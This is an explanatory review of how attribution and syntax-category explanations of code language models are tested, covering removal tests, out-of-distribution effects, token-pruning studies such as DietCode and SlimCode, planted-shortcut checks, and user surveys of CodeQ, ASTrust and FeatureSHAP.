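In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) compared six attribution methods on DistilBERT, a small language model. The task was to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four of the methods use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the model's internal representation of a token. The other two, LIME and a version of SHAP, remove or mask tokens. For each of 9,842 sentence pairs, the researchers looked at the four tokens each method scored highest.

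Three of the gradient methods gave about a tenth of these places to punctuation, while the other methods selected it less often. Nearly every sentence in the data ends with a full stop, so punctuation could hardly have helped the model choose an answer. Kamp and colleagues think the three methods may have found roughly the right part of the sentence but the wrong token. A category chart from one of these methods could therefore suggest that the model relies on punctuation when the pattern comes from the method. CodeQ's punctuation counts may have the same problem, because they come from a single method.

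The methods also disagreed within phrases. The team examined 1,963 phrases made of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". The Vanilla Gradient method selected the noun in 99 per cent of them. In nearly half of those cases, a variant that multiplies the gradient by the input selected the determiner. Each method usually selected only one of the two words, so an analyst using the first would report that the model relies on nouns, while an analyst using the second would give determiners a much larger role. For this reason, Kamp and colleagues doubt that adding up token scores within phrases is sensible at all.

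They instead counted a phrase as selected if a method had chosen any token in it. On a scale from 0.5 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), pairs of methods averaged 0.61 on tokens and 0.69 on phrases. Random selections would score 0.54 and 0.57, so the methods seem to agree more on phrases even after accounting for chance. But the random selections were based on a fixed size of four tokens, while the real ones varied in length and averaged about seven tokens for two of the methods. Selecting more tokens makes agreement by chance more likely.

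A second baseline in the same paper avoids this problem. The researchers shuffled each method's scores within every sentence pair and measured how well the shuffled scores agreed with the originals. Over the six methods, this agreement averaged 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. Agreement between different methods was about 0.03 higher in both cases, so most of the apparent advantage of phrases disappears. Integrated Gradient, one of the methods that often selected punctuation, agreed less with every other method than with its own shuffled scores. When the researchers ignored negative scores in setting the selection threshold, the results improved and all six methods beat their baselines.

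For code, an analyst could score the same predictions with a second method, keeping the token categories and summary statistic the same. The two methods should work differently, such as one that removes tokens and one that uses gradients, because similar methods may share the same errors. If a category ranks high under one method and low under the other, the analyst should report its rank as uncertain. The analyst can again shuffle the scores to estimate how much agreement to expect by chance. Agreement makes a category ranking more credible, but it cannot replace removal tests on the model itself, because both methods can be wrong.

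## How can one check that a category matters to the model itself?

To check whether a category matters to the model itself, an analyst has to change the input and run the model again. The most direct way is to remove the category's tokens and measure how much worse the prediction gets.

### Removing a category, or keeping only that category

Suppose a model gives the next token of a Python function a probability of 0.80, and the prompt contains 40 indentation tokens. Removing them lowers the probability to 0.50, but some of that drop may come from losing so many tokens, whatever their category. To check, the analyst removes 40 random tokens and averages the result over many draws. The probability then falls to 0.45. Indentation affects this prediction, but less than the same number of random tokens does on average.

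The opposite test keeps only the category's tokens and removes the rest of the prompt. If the model assigns the correct token a probability of 0.02 from the 40 indentation tokens alone, and 0.10 from 40 random prompt tokens, indentation is also a worse basis for the prediction than a random sample of the same size.

The standard names for these measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, define them for the tokens that an explanation selects. For a category *C*, an input *x* and a predicted token *w*, they become

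comprehensiveness = P(*w* | *x*) − P(*w* | *x* without *C*),

sufficiency = P(*w* | *x*) − P(*w* | *C* alone).

In the example, indentation has a comprehensiveness of 0.30 and a sufficiency of 0.78, compared with 0.35 and 0.70 for random tokens. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower value means the tokens are closer to being sufficient. Either measure can be negative if the model becomes more confident after losing part of its input.

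DeYoung and colleagues show why the random comparison is necessary. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, they removed the tokens with the highest attention weights and found an average comprehensiveness of 0.037. Removing random tokens gave 0.034, so almost none of the effect came from choosing tokens by attention. Choosing them with LIME, on the same model, gave 0.212.

The two measures can disagree when either of two tokens is enough for a prediction, as with the two earlier occurrences of "b" in `add_numbers`. The removal test alone would then underestimate a category that contains only one of them.

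If 40 of a prompt's 100 tokens are indentation, 40 tokens drawn at random from the whole prompt will include 16 indentation tokens on average. This overlap blurs the comparison, so it is better to draw from the other 60. The drawn tokens should also be about as far from the prediction as the indentation tokens are, since a model often depends most on the last few tokens.

When the output is a whole passage, a single probability isn't enough. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the average log probability of the original output,

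*S* = (1/*ℓ*) Σ log P(*y*ₜ | *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*),

where *ℓ* is the number of output tokens *y*ₜ. The formula lets the model see the earlier part of its own output at each step. For code, this can hide an effect. After the analyst removes the indentation from the prompt, the output still contains correctly indented lines, and the model can copy the pattern from those.

### Code unlike any the model has seen

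Code with tokens removed, such as `return a b`, is unlike a model's training data, so a prediction may fail only because the text is strange.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject one version of this objection. For a given trained model, they argue, there is no doubt that removing the tokens caused the change, since nothing else was altered. Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on input of a kind that never occurred in training, the output depends partly on the random numbers used to start training and on the designers' choices.

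They illustrate this with a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a classification, the analyst replaces the word with a mask, a special token that stands for missing text. Every explanation then depends on how the model classifies a lone mask, and the training examples don't show how it should do so.

Comparing with random tokens solves only part of the problem, because the two inputs may not be equally strange. Removing all the indentation leaves every line legible, whereas removing 40 random tokens cuts names in half and leaves brackets unmatched. In the example above, this extra damage could explain the lower probability after random removal (0.45 compared with 0.50), in which case indentation matters more than it appears to in the test.

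### Training on partial input

Hase and colleagues propose making stripped text familiar to the model by adding a second copy of every training example, with the same correct answer but only 5 to 50 per cent of its tokens. This is nearly the same as the word dropout in CodeQ. Their method improved accuracy on stripped text by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on complete text by 0.7 points, on average over six datasets.

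Retraining the models also changes the explanations considerably. For yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, Hase and colleagues searched for the tokens whose removal would lower the model's confidence most. Removing the best sets they found lowered confidence by 73 points in ordinary models, but by only 48 in the retrained ones. They attribute such differences to the strangeness of inputs with missing tokens, which makes it easy to push an ordinary model's confidence towards 0 or 1.

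To test sufficiency on a sentence-pair task, the team tried many random sets of tokens on each example and kept the best one. Ordinary models were slightly more confident with these sets than with the full text. In the retrained models, confidence fell by 15 points even with the best sets. Even a random search can therefore find sufficient tokens in an ordinary model, which weakens the claim by Khati and colleagues that greedy rationales are faithful by design. CodeQ's retraining reduces this problem, but a separate test is still needed.

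A team still building its model can avoid explaining a modified copy by training on partial input from the start and releasing that version. For an existing model, the best available check is to run the removal test on both the original and the retrained copy. If both tests rank the categories in the same order, that order probably didn't come from the strange input or the retraining.

### Replacing tokens instead of deleting them

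Hase and colleagues also compared five ways to take a token out of the input:

- deleting it, so that the text becomes shorter;
- replacing it with a mask token;
- blocking the model's attention to it;
- replacing its internal representation with zeros;
- filling the gap with likely words from another model and averaging the results.

They applied each method to the same random tokens and measured the classifiers' accuracy, assuming that higher accuracy means less strange input. Accuracy was highest with masks and blocked attention. Compared with the best method, zeros were up to 10 points worse, and filling the gaps was regularly more than 10 points worse. In a test on film reviews, deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocked attention. After the classifiers were trained on partial input, the differences between the methods almost disappeared.

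Many models that write code have no mask token, but an analyst with access to the model's internals can block attention instead. This keeps the remaining tokens in their original positions, whereas deletion moves them closer together.

Filling gaps with a model's predictions has a particular weakness when the missing tokens are syntax. A good model would restore nearly every missing bracket and colon from the rest of the line, because the grammar leaves little choice. The input would then barely change, and punctuation would seem unimportant even if the model being explained relied on it heavily.

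An analyst could also replace a token with another from the same category, such as a plus sign with a minus sign. The code stays valid but does something different, so a change in the model's prediction may be due to the new operator as much as to the loss of the old one.

### Edits that keep the program's meaning

Some edits change a program's text without changing what it does. Renaming variables, reformatting and rewriting a loop all leave the model with normal code, and the analyst doesn't need to retrain anything. Take the loop that adds up a list of prices:

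```
for price in prices:
    total = total + price
```

It can also be written like this:

```
i = 0
while i < len(prices):
    total = total + prices[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The two versions are interchangeable as long as later code doesn't use `price` or `i`. If the model's prediction of the next line depends on what the loop does, it should be about the same after either version, but it may change if the model relies on the `for` pattern.

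These edits test less than removal does. Changing indentation from four spaces to two shows whether the model relies on the width of the indentation, but not whether it uses indentation to tell which lines belong to a loop, because the new indentation still marks those lines. Similarly, renaming shows how much the choice of names matters, but no edit can remove all names from a working program.

An edit often affects several categories at once. Rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop can add an index, a comparison, two numbers and a call to `len`, so a changed prediction may have little to do with loops. A second edit of about the same size elsewhere in the program can serve as a control. When an edit renames variables, the new names should be ordinary, since replacing `price` with `v1` makes the code somewhat unnatural, which the edit was meant to avoid.

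Editing the code can change the correct next token. If the analyst renames `b` to `second` in `add_numbers`, the model should predict `second` where `b` was correct before. The tokenizer may split the new name into several tokens, so the analyst has to multiply their probabilities before comparing. Even then, some change is normal, since Li and colleagues found that changing only how the tokenizer splits a program alters some predictions.

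### Attention and removal compared: DietCode and SlimCode

Research on shortening programs allows a comparison between attention scores and removal tests. It aims to reduce the computation models require by dropping tokens they don't need. In *Diet Code Is Healthy*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced DietCode, which uses attention to choose which tokens to drop. They averaged CodeBERT's attention weights over more than 100,000 Java functions and sorted statements into 21 categories. Method signatures received the most attention (0.0041), and return statements, arithmetic and calls to other methods also ranked high. Loops and `case` statements ranked low, with `case` last at 0.0023.

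Two years later, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Is the Best*, removed whole categories from Java code and measured the effect on two tasks. In code search, a model looks for the function that fits a description, and its score is the average of 1 divided by the correct function's rank. In summarisation, it describes a function in English. The team also removed 10 to 50 per cent of all tokens at random. The study does not match the random removals to the categories' sizes, but interpolating between its figures gives an estimate. The table shows by how many per cent CodeBERT's score fell:

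| Removed tokens | Search | Search, random tokens | Summaries | Summaries, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method signatures | 12.7 | 5.9 | 14.6 | 6.7 |
| Variable names | 12.5 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Method calls | 8.2 | 12.1 | 2.2 | 11.0 |
| Control structures | 3.8 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 7.2 |
| Symbols | 2.8 | 17.8 | 0.6 | 19.0 |

Control structures here include keywords such as `if` and `for` and their conditions. Symbols are brackets, separators and operators. They make up just over half of all tokens, so their random figures are those for 50 per cent of tokens.

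Signatures rank first in both attention and the removal test, and control structures rank low in both. Method calls receive a lot of attention, but removing them did less damage than removing random tokens. Without that comparison, the 8.2 per cent fall in search performance would have made method calls look important. The categories also overlap, since a variable name can be part of a method call or a condition, so their effects can't be added together.

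These results describe CodeBERT models that had adapted to the missing tokens, because Wang and colleagues removed the tokens from each task's training data as well as its test data. A small fall in score therefore shows that a model can learn to do without brackets, but not that a model trained on complete code ignores them. The design probably also puts random removal at a disadvantage, because code without any symbols is consistent, while random gaps differ from one function to the next. In summarisation, removing the first 10 per cent of tokens at random lowered the score by 6.6 per cent, and removing the next 10 per cent lowered it by less than one point more.

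The limit on input length, which was 200 tokens for search and 256 for summarisation, also complicates removal tests. Removing brackets from a long function can make room for code from its end that was previously cut off. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why some shortened programs gave better results than complete ones. A removal test should therefore use functions that fit within the limit before anything is removed.

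The same study includes a test without retraining. GPT-4 had to decide whether a description matched a piece of code. Half of the 400 pairs matched, so guessing would give a score of 0.50. With complete code, it scored 0.85. In the table, each category appears next to the random removal that shortened the input by the most similar amount:

| Removed tokens | Reduction in input | Score | Score, random tokens (reduction) |
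|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 38% | 0.78 | 0.63 (35%) |
| Method calls | 29% | 0.70 | 0.64 (28%) |
| Control structures | 14% | 0.65 | 0.68 (14%) |
| Variable names | 13% | 0.66 | 0.68 (14%) |
| Method signatures | 7% | 0.70 | 0.74 (7%) |

With 400 pairs, differences of up to about 0.06 could be due to chance. Only symbols clearly stand out, and they again matter less than their number suggests. Removing control structures did fairly little harm to CodeBERT, but here it does about as much damage as removing random tokens. This discrepancy with CodeBERT may come from the model, the task format or the lack of retraining.

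### Does attention find the right tokens?

DietCode's pruning also tests its attention scores. In their own study, Zhang and colleagues cut inputs to 60 per cent of their length. CodeBERT's search score for Java was 0.74 with complete code, 0.71 when they selected tokens by attention, and 0.68 when they dropped tokens at random. For Python, the scores were 0.84, 0.81 and 0.80. Attention was somewhat informative, at least for models trained on the shortened code.

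With GPT-4, the order reversed, and DietCode scored below random removal at all five levels, for example 0.56 compared with 0.63 when half of the code was removed. DietCode drops whole statements, and Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 can't reconstruct them. The attention scores also can't have come from GPT-4, whose internals were not accessible, and such scores don't transfer well between models. The rankings of the 1,000 highest-scoring tokens in CodeBERT and CodeT5 had a correlation of only 0.43.

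Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *LEANCODE*, tested both pruning methods on models that had trained on complete code. This is closer to a removal test, because the models had no chance to adapt. The table shows how far CodeBERT's search score fell at the 50 per cent setting:

| Method | Trained on shortened code (2024) | Trained on complete code (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| DietCode (by attention) | 11% | 41% |
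| SlimCode (by fixed category ranks) | 2% | 18% |

The 2024 team used its category results to build SlimCode, a pruning method that removes symbols early and signatures late. Both methods did far worse in 2025, but retraining isn't the only difference between the two studies. In 2024, the pruning shortened only functions that exceeded a target length, and many short functions therefore lost few tokens or none. In 2025, every function lost half its tokens, and the input limit was 512 tokens.

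The 2025 study also found a problem with averaging attention. The same token can receive high attention in a method signature and low attention in a condition. Averaging each token over the whole dataset gives the 21 statement categories mean attention between 2.4 and 3.3, while averaging it separately within each category widens the range to 1.6 to 5.9. The new method, LeanCode, uses these separate averages, and its search score fell by only 5 per cent at the 50 per cent setting. LeanCode also uses different attention weights from DietCode and never drops whole statements, so the averaging may explain only part of the improvement.

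Wang and colleagues gave shortened code to GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-4. With half the code removed, DietCode's score was 0.78, compared with 0.82 for complete code. The 2024 study had found a fall from 0.85 to 0.56. The newer model may handle missing code better, but the 2025 prompt also included a statement that the code was incomplete. An analyst who runs removal tests on a chat model should therefore use the same instructions throughout and report them.

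### Planted shortcuts

With all of these tests, researchers have to infer what a model relies on. They can avoid this by training a model to rely on a category they have chosen, then checking whether the explanation identifies it.

Suppose a team takes 10,000 Python functions, labels each one A or B by tossing a coin, and adds the line `assert True` to every function labelled A. Nothing else in the code predicts the label. If a model trained on these functions correctly labels 99 per cent of new functions prepared the same way, it must be using the added line. To confirm this, the team can remove the line from A functions, which should change most of the model's answers to B. A category-level explanation of the model should then rank asserts first.

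If it doesn't, the token scores show where the error arose. The attribution method may have given high scores to unrelated tokens. Or it may have correctly scored the token `True`, which the grouping then counted under Boolean values instead of asserts. In that case the token-level explanation is right, but the category chart doesn't show that the model responds to an assert statement.

In a harder version of this check, every function contains a loop and a variable called `tmp`, and the label depends on whether `tmp` is inside the loop. Neither identifiers nor loops predict the label by themselves, so a chart with one score per category can't show what the model has learned.

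Planted shortcuts are an artificially easy test, because a single line that decides the model's output is easier to find than the many weak cues in ordinary code. A method that fails this test is unreliable, but passing it doesn't show that the method will work on a model nobody has manipulated.

### A testing protocol

The following steps go from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. **Remove the category, then keep only the category.** Use predictions from many different programs and compare each result with random tokens. With 200 predictions and 20 random draws per test, this takes 43 runs per prediction, or 8,600 in total.
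2. **Repeat the tests with another way of taking tokens out**, such as blocking attention instead of deleting. This roughly doubles the number of runs. If the order of the categories changes, the ranking is uncertain.
3. **Edit the programs without changing their meaning.** The computation is cheap, but someone has to write the edits and run the programs to confirm that they still do the same thing.
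4. **Train a copy of the model on partial input** and repeat the first step on it. Compare the order of the categories in the copy and the original.
5. **Plant shortcuts in several newly trained models**, and run the entire explanation method on them, including the grouping.

If a category has no more effect than random tokens in the first two steps, and does no better than they do when kept alone, the analyst has little reason to run the remaining steps. If that category scored high in the original explanation, the score must have another cause, such as the category's size or the attribution method.

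## Do syntax categories help people judge a model correctly?

A category score can pass every removal test and still not help a programmer decide whether to accept generated code. CodeQ, ASTrust and FeatureSHAP each surveyed people about their explanations, but mostly collected opinions. None of the three reports how often participants found an error or correctly predicted what a model would do.

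| Study | Valid responses | Comparison | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQ | 37 | none | opinions, and overlap with tokens that people chose |
| ASTrust | 24 | a token view and a group without explanations | opinions, including trust in the model |
| FeatureSHAP | 37 | none | opinions |

All three teams showed explanations of single outputs. Nobody tested whether a chart of category scores over a whole dataset helps people understand a model, although CodeQ and ASTrust base their broadest claims on such charts.

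### CodeQ: ratings without a comparison

For the CodeQ survey, Palacio and colleagues approached 86 people in their professional network and kept 37 responses, from researchers and developers. Each participant saw five Python completions and five Java tests, and eight of the ten outputs were wrong. Participants first marked the tokens they thought were responsible for a prediction and said whether the code was correct. They then saw CodeQ's explanations of the same predictions and rated them. These are some of the ratings, in percentages:

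| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations based on the syntax tree are informative | 78 | 22 | 0 |
| They are easy to read | 52 | 27 | 21 |
| CodeQ is useful for fine-tuning a model | 89 | 11 | 0 |
| CodeQ is useful for debugging a model | 56 | 22 | 22 |
| CodeQ is reliable for code completion | 54 | 25 | 21 |

The explanations of Java tests, which grouped tokens by their place in the file, got similar ratings: 79 per cent found them informative and 59 per cent found them readable.

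We cannot tell how much of this approval is due to the categories, because there was no second kind of explanation to compare. A plain list of tokens might also have seemed informative to 78 per cent of participants. The high rating for fine-tuning is a guess about future use, since no participant fine-tuned a model. The reliability ratings are even weaker evidence, because the team did not tell participants how the method worked, so participants could judge its reliability only by whether the explanations looked right.

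The team also asked whether CodeQ helps to infer causal relationships between input and output. Most respondents (81 per cent) agreed, but their agreement doesn't show that the relationships are causal.

Participants in the survey judged whether each output was correct before they saw the explanation. A more useful survey would have asked them again afterwards and compared the answers. The paper doesn't report even the first judgements. Accuracy alone would also have been a poor measure, because eight of the ten outputs were wrong and someone who rejected everything would have scored 80 per cent. Khati and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 version that the study had neither a baseline nor a task-based test.

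### ASTrust: a comparison with very small groups

The ASTrust study compared four groups. Palacio and colleagues received 27 completed surveys and kept 24. Each participant saw four completions by GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model that the paper sometimes calls GPT-3. One group got no explanation, one saw the tokens in a row with their probabilities, and two saw a syntax tree with a confidence score at every node. One of these two groups saw a partial tree, which covered only the generated code, and the other saw a complete tree, which also included the prompt.

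The percentages in the paper imply that seven people saw the token view, seven the partial tree and six the complete tree. That leaves four for the group without an explanation. In numbers of people, the main results are:

| Answer | Token view (7) | Partial tree (7) | Complete tree (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visualisation was useful | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| It was easy to read | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| It was unnecessarily complex | 3 | 1 | 4 |
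| The model is highly reliable | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The model is not reliable | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants rated the partial tree best for readability, but more of them found the token view useful. When asked about each completion separately, they called the token view's information useful in half of their answers, compared with 39 per cent for the partial tree and 42 per cent for the complete one. The paper nevertheless concludes that participants viewed the trees most favourably. Its combined figure of 44 per cent for the trees can't be right, because an average of two numbers can't exceed both.

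Palacio and colleagues put more weight on the question about reliability. Two people with the token view called the model highly reliable, and nobody with a tree did. Since all four examples contained errors, the researchers take distrust as a sign that the trees helped. But if two of these 20 people would have trusted the model whatever they saw, there is an 11 per cent chance that both would have been in the token group. The published table has no reliability figures for the group without an explanation, so it is also unclear whether any of the views changed people's trust.

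Even with larger groups, an explanation that makes people suspicious of all code would appear to work perfectly, because every example contains an error. According to the paper's description of the survey, the errors were also in the prompts. A model that continues faulty code may still be reliable on sound code.

The written answers are a little more informative. People without an explanation speculated about the training data, suggesting for example that the model had seen too few cases to tell `=` from `==`. Those with an explanation often pointed to low probabilities, and one noted that an equals sign had a probability of only 0.0096. Averaging that probability with those of the other tokens in the statement could have hidden it.

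### FeatureSHAP: agreement under the name of faithfulness

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* describes its 37 participants as practitioners. They came from the researchers' academic network and included 18 doctoral students, eight master's students and seven people working in industry. Each participant rated six explanations of GPT-4.1-nano outputs, three for code generation and three for code summaries. The explanations used colours and percentages to show how much each requirement or statement had contributed to the output.

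The median ratings for faithfulness and usefulness were 4 out of 5 on both tasks. One of the code-generation examples had a median faithfulness rating of 3.

To measure faithfulness, Vitale and colleagues asked participants whether the most strongly highlighted parts were the most important to the model's output. Participants saw only the input, the output and the highlighting. They could compare the highlighting with their own expectations but not with the model's behaviour, so their answers measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

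The usefulness questions were closer to real work. Participants rated whether the highlighting helped them see if a summary matched the code, and whether it would help them accept, change or reject the output. But the team chose the examples by length, without considering whether the outputs were correct, so the ratings can't show whether anyone's decisions improved. The paper's claim that FeatureSHAP helps people make more informed decisions is based on the participants' own impression that it would.

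### Comparing human and model rationales

CodeQ's survey also compared the tokens people marked with the tokens in the rationales. The measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items in both sets together:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

The similarity is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose a programmer explains the final "b" of `add_numbers` with `return`, `+` and the `b` in the parameter list, while the rationale contains `def`, `(` and the same `b`. The sets share one token out of five, so the similarity is 0.2. If the greedy search had picked the `b` in the docstring instead, the similarity would be 0, even though both sets would still contain the name "b".

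The average was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for test generation. Palacio and colleagues conclude that the model and the participants reasoned differently. That is possible, especially for such a weak model, but the scores could also have two other causes.

One possible explanation for a mismatch is that the rationales are wrong about the model. The paper explicitly assumes that they are accurate and reflect the model's decisions. It therefore has to treat any mismatch as a difference in reasoning, so the comparison can't provide evidence for the assumption.

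The participants' task also differed from the algorithm's. The greedy search looks for tokens that suffice for the model's prediction, whereas a programmer asked to name the responsible tokens will probably look for good reasons to write the predicted token. For the eight wrong outputs, there may be no good reasons, because the programmer would have written something else. In that case, we should expect low overlap whatever the model did.

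The similarity also depends on the sizes of the sets. If a person marks three tokens and the rationale contains those three and nine others, the similarity is 0.25. Chance agreement depends on how many tokens the text has. Two random selections of five tokens have an average similarity of about 0.03 in a text of 100 tokens and about 0.15 in a text of 20. The paper gives no chance level for either task, so part of the gap between 0.074 and 0.306 could come from the lengths of the texts and the selections.

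Eye tracking lets researchers compare models with people without asking people for their reasons. *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (2024) recorded how often and how long programmers looked at parts of a program while they summarised it, and compared these measurements with SHAP scores for language models on the same task. It found no statistically significant relationship. Closer agreement with the programmers' gaze was also not associated with better summaries.

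This result casts doubt on the idea that human-like attention is a sign of a good model, but gaze is an imperfect measure of importance. A programmer may look at a line for a long time because it is confusing, and may understand a familiar keyword at a glance. SHAP scores also have errors, so the lack of a relationship doesn't show that people and models use different information.

### Convincing explanations of wrong outputs

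In the CodeQ survey, the tokens that people chose for code completion had almost nothing in common with the rationales, yet participants agreed with the rationales in 53.6 per cent of cases once they saw them. For test generation, participants agreed in 62 per cent of cases.

A harmless interpretation is that a prediction can have several reasonable explanations, and a person may recognise one without having thought of it. But people may also accept almost any explanation that uses familiar terms. If a chart attributes the keyword `else` to "conditionals", the label fits so well that few programmers will check which tokens it stands for. Showing some participants rationales from a different prediction would distinguish these possibilities, but none of the three teams did this.

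Experiments outside programming suggest the risk is real. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people work with an AI system on tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, where the explanations highlighted influential words. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. They did not make the people and the system together more accurate than when people saw only the recommendation and its confidence.

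Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with language models in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an experiment with 308 participants. People relied more on answers that came with supporting details, including incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the details were inconsistent or the answer cited sources. The model wrote these explanations as text, so they differ from a chart of token scores, but the result suggests that people use signs of error if the explanation reveals any.

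People can understand a model better and yet be worse at catching its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded these participants.

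None of these experiments used syntax categories, and the ASTrust results are weak evidence of less trust in the model. Still, category labels make it easy to leave out signs of error. Khati and colleagues propose a programming tool that would show developers a plain-language message saying that a certain variable name had heavily influenced the output. The full heatmaps and tables would appear only in a separate debugging mode. The short message would omit the spread of the scores and the other tokens that might have been sufficient.

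### The case against token lists

The opposing argument is that a faithful explanation is worthless if nobody can use it. Vitale and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for a function and sets several conditions, such as which letters count as vowels. Scoring every token separately scatters the importance over dozens of fragments, whereas with one score per requirement a developer can see at once that the last requirement hardly mattered. The model may have ignored that requirement, which is a reason to check the code, or the requirement may have been unnecessary because the model produced the right result anyway.

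Some participants in the CodeQ survey called token-level methods "too fine-grained", and people in the ASTrust study disliked seeing scores for white space and punctuation. These complaints are plausible, and they will matter more for programs longer than the ASTrust examples, which had only 80 to 139 tokens.

But in the only direct comparison, four of seven people found the token view useful, which gives little support to the claim that token views are unusable. Grouping helps only if it leaves the reader with less to look at. Four of six people found the complete tree unnecessarily complex, and some complained of too much information, which is the same fault that critics find in token lists.

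A tool could also show both categories and token scores. ASTrust's participants suggested a tree with collapsible branches, which would let a developer start with a few categories and open one to see the token scores inside it. An experiment would need to test whether people open the categories or stop at a label that looks right.

### A study that could decide

Such an experiment needs at least four groups, all looking at the same outputs:

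- no explanation;
- token scores;
- category scores calculated from those token scores;
- category scores calculated after shuffling the token scores.

To test for persuasion, the last group would see charts with the same labels and design as the real ones but no information about which tokens mattered. If participants find these just as convincing, high ratings for the real charts are very little evidence that the charts help people judge the model.

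Half of the outputs should be correct. Participants would decide whether to accept each output and mark the error in any they reject. The researchers would report acceptance separately for correct and wrong outputs. Suppose people without an explanation accept 70 per cent of the correct outputs and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, and people with categories accept 85 and 55 per cent. The categories have increased trust, but both groups make the right decision 65 per cent of the time.

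A second task would test whether participants understand the model. The researchers could ask them whether the model would still predict the same token if the docstring were removed or a variable renamed, then run the model to check. This question has a known answer even when the participants' idea of good reasoning differs from the model's. For global charts, participants could study the category scores from one set of programs and make such predictions for new ones.

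Testing this would take many more judgements than the existing surveys collected. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent takes about 350 independent judgements per group, and more in practice, because judgements by one person or about one program tend to be similar. The ASTrust groups produced at most 28 judgements each, with four examples per participant.

If the category group judges code better than both the token group and the group with shuffled scores, the case for categories is strong. If it is only faster, a developer may still prefer categories for a first look. If it accepts more wrong outputs than the group without explanations, the familiar labels are harmful, even if people say they are informative.
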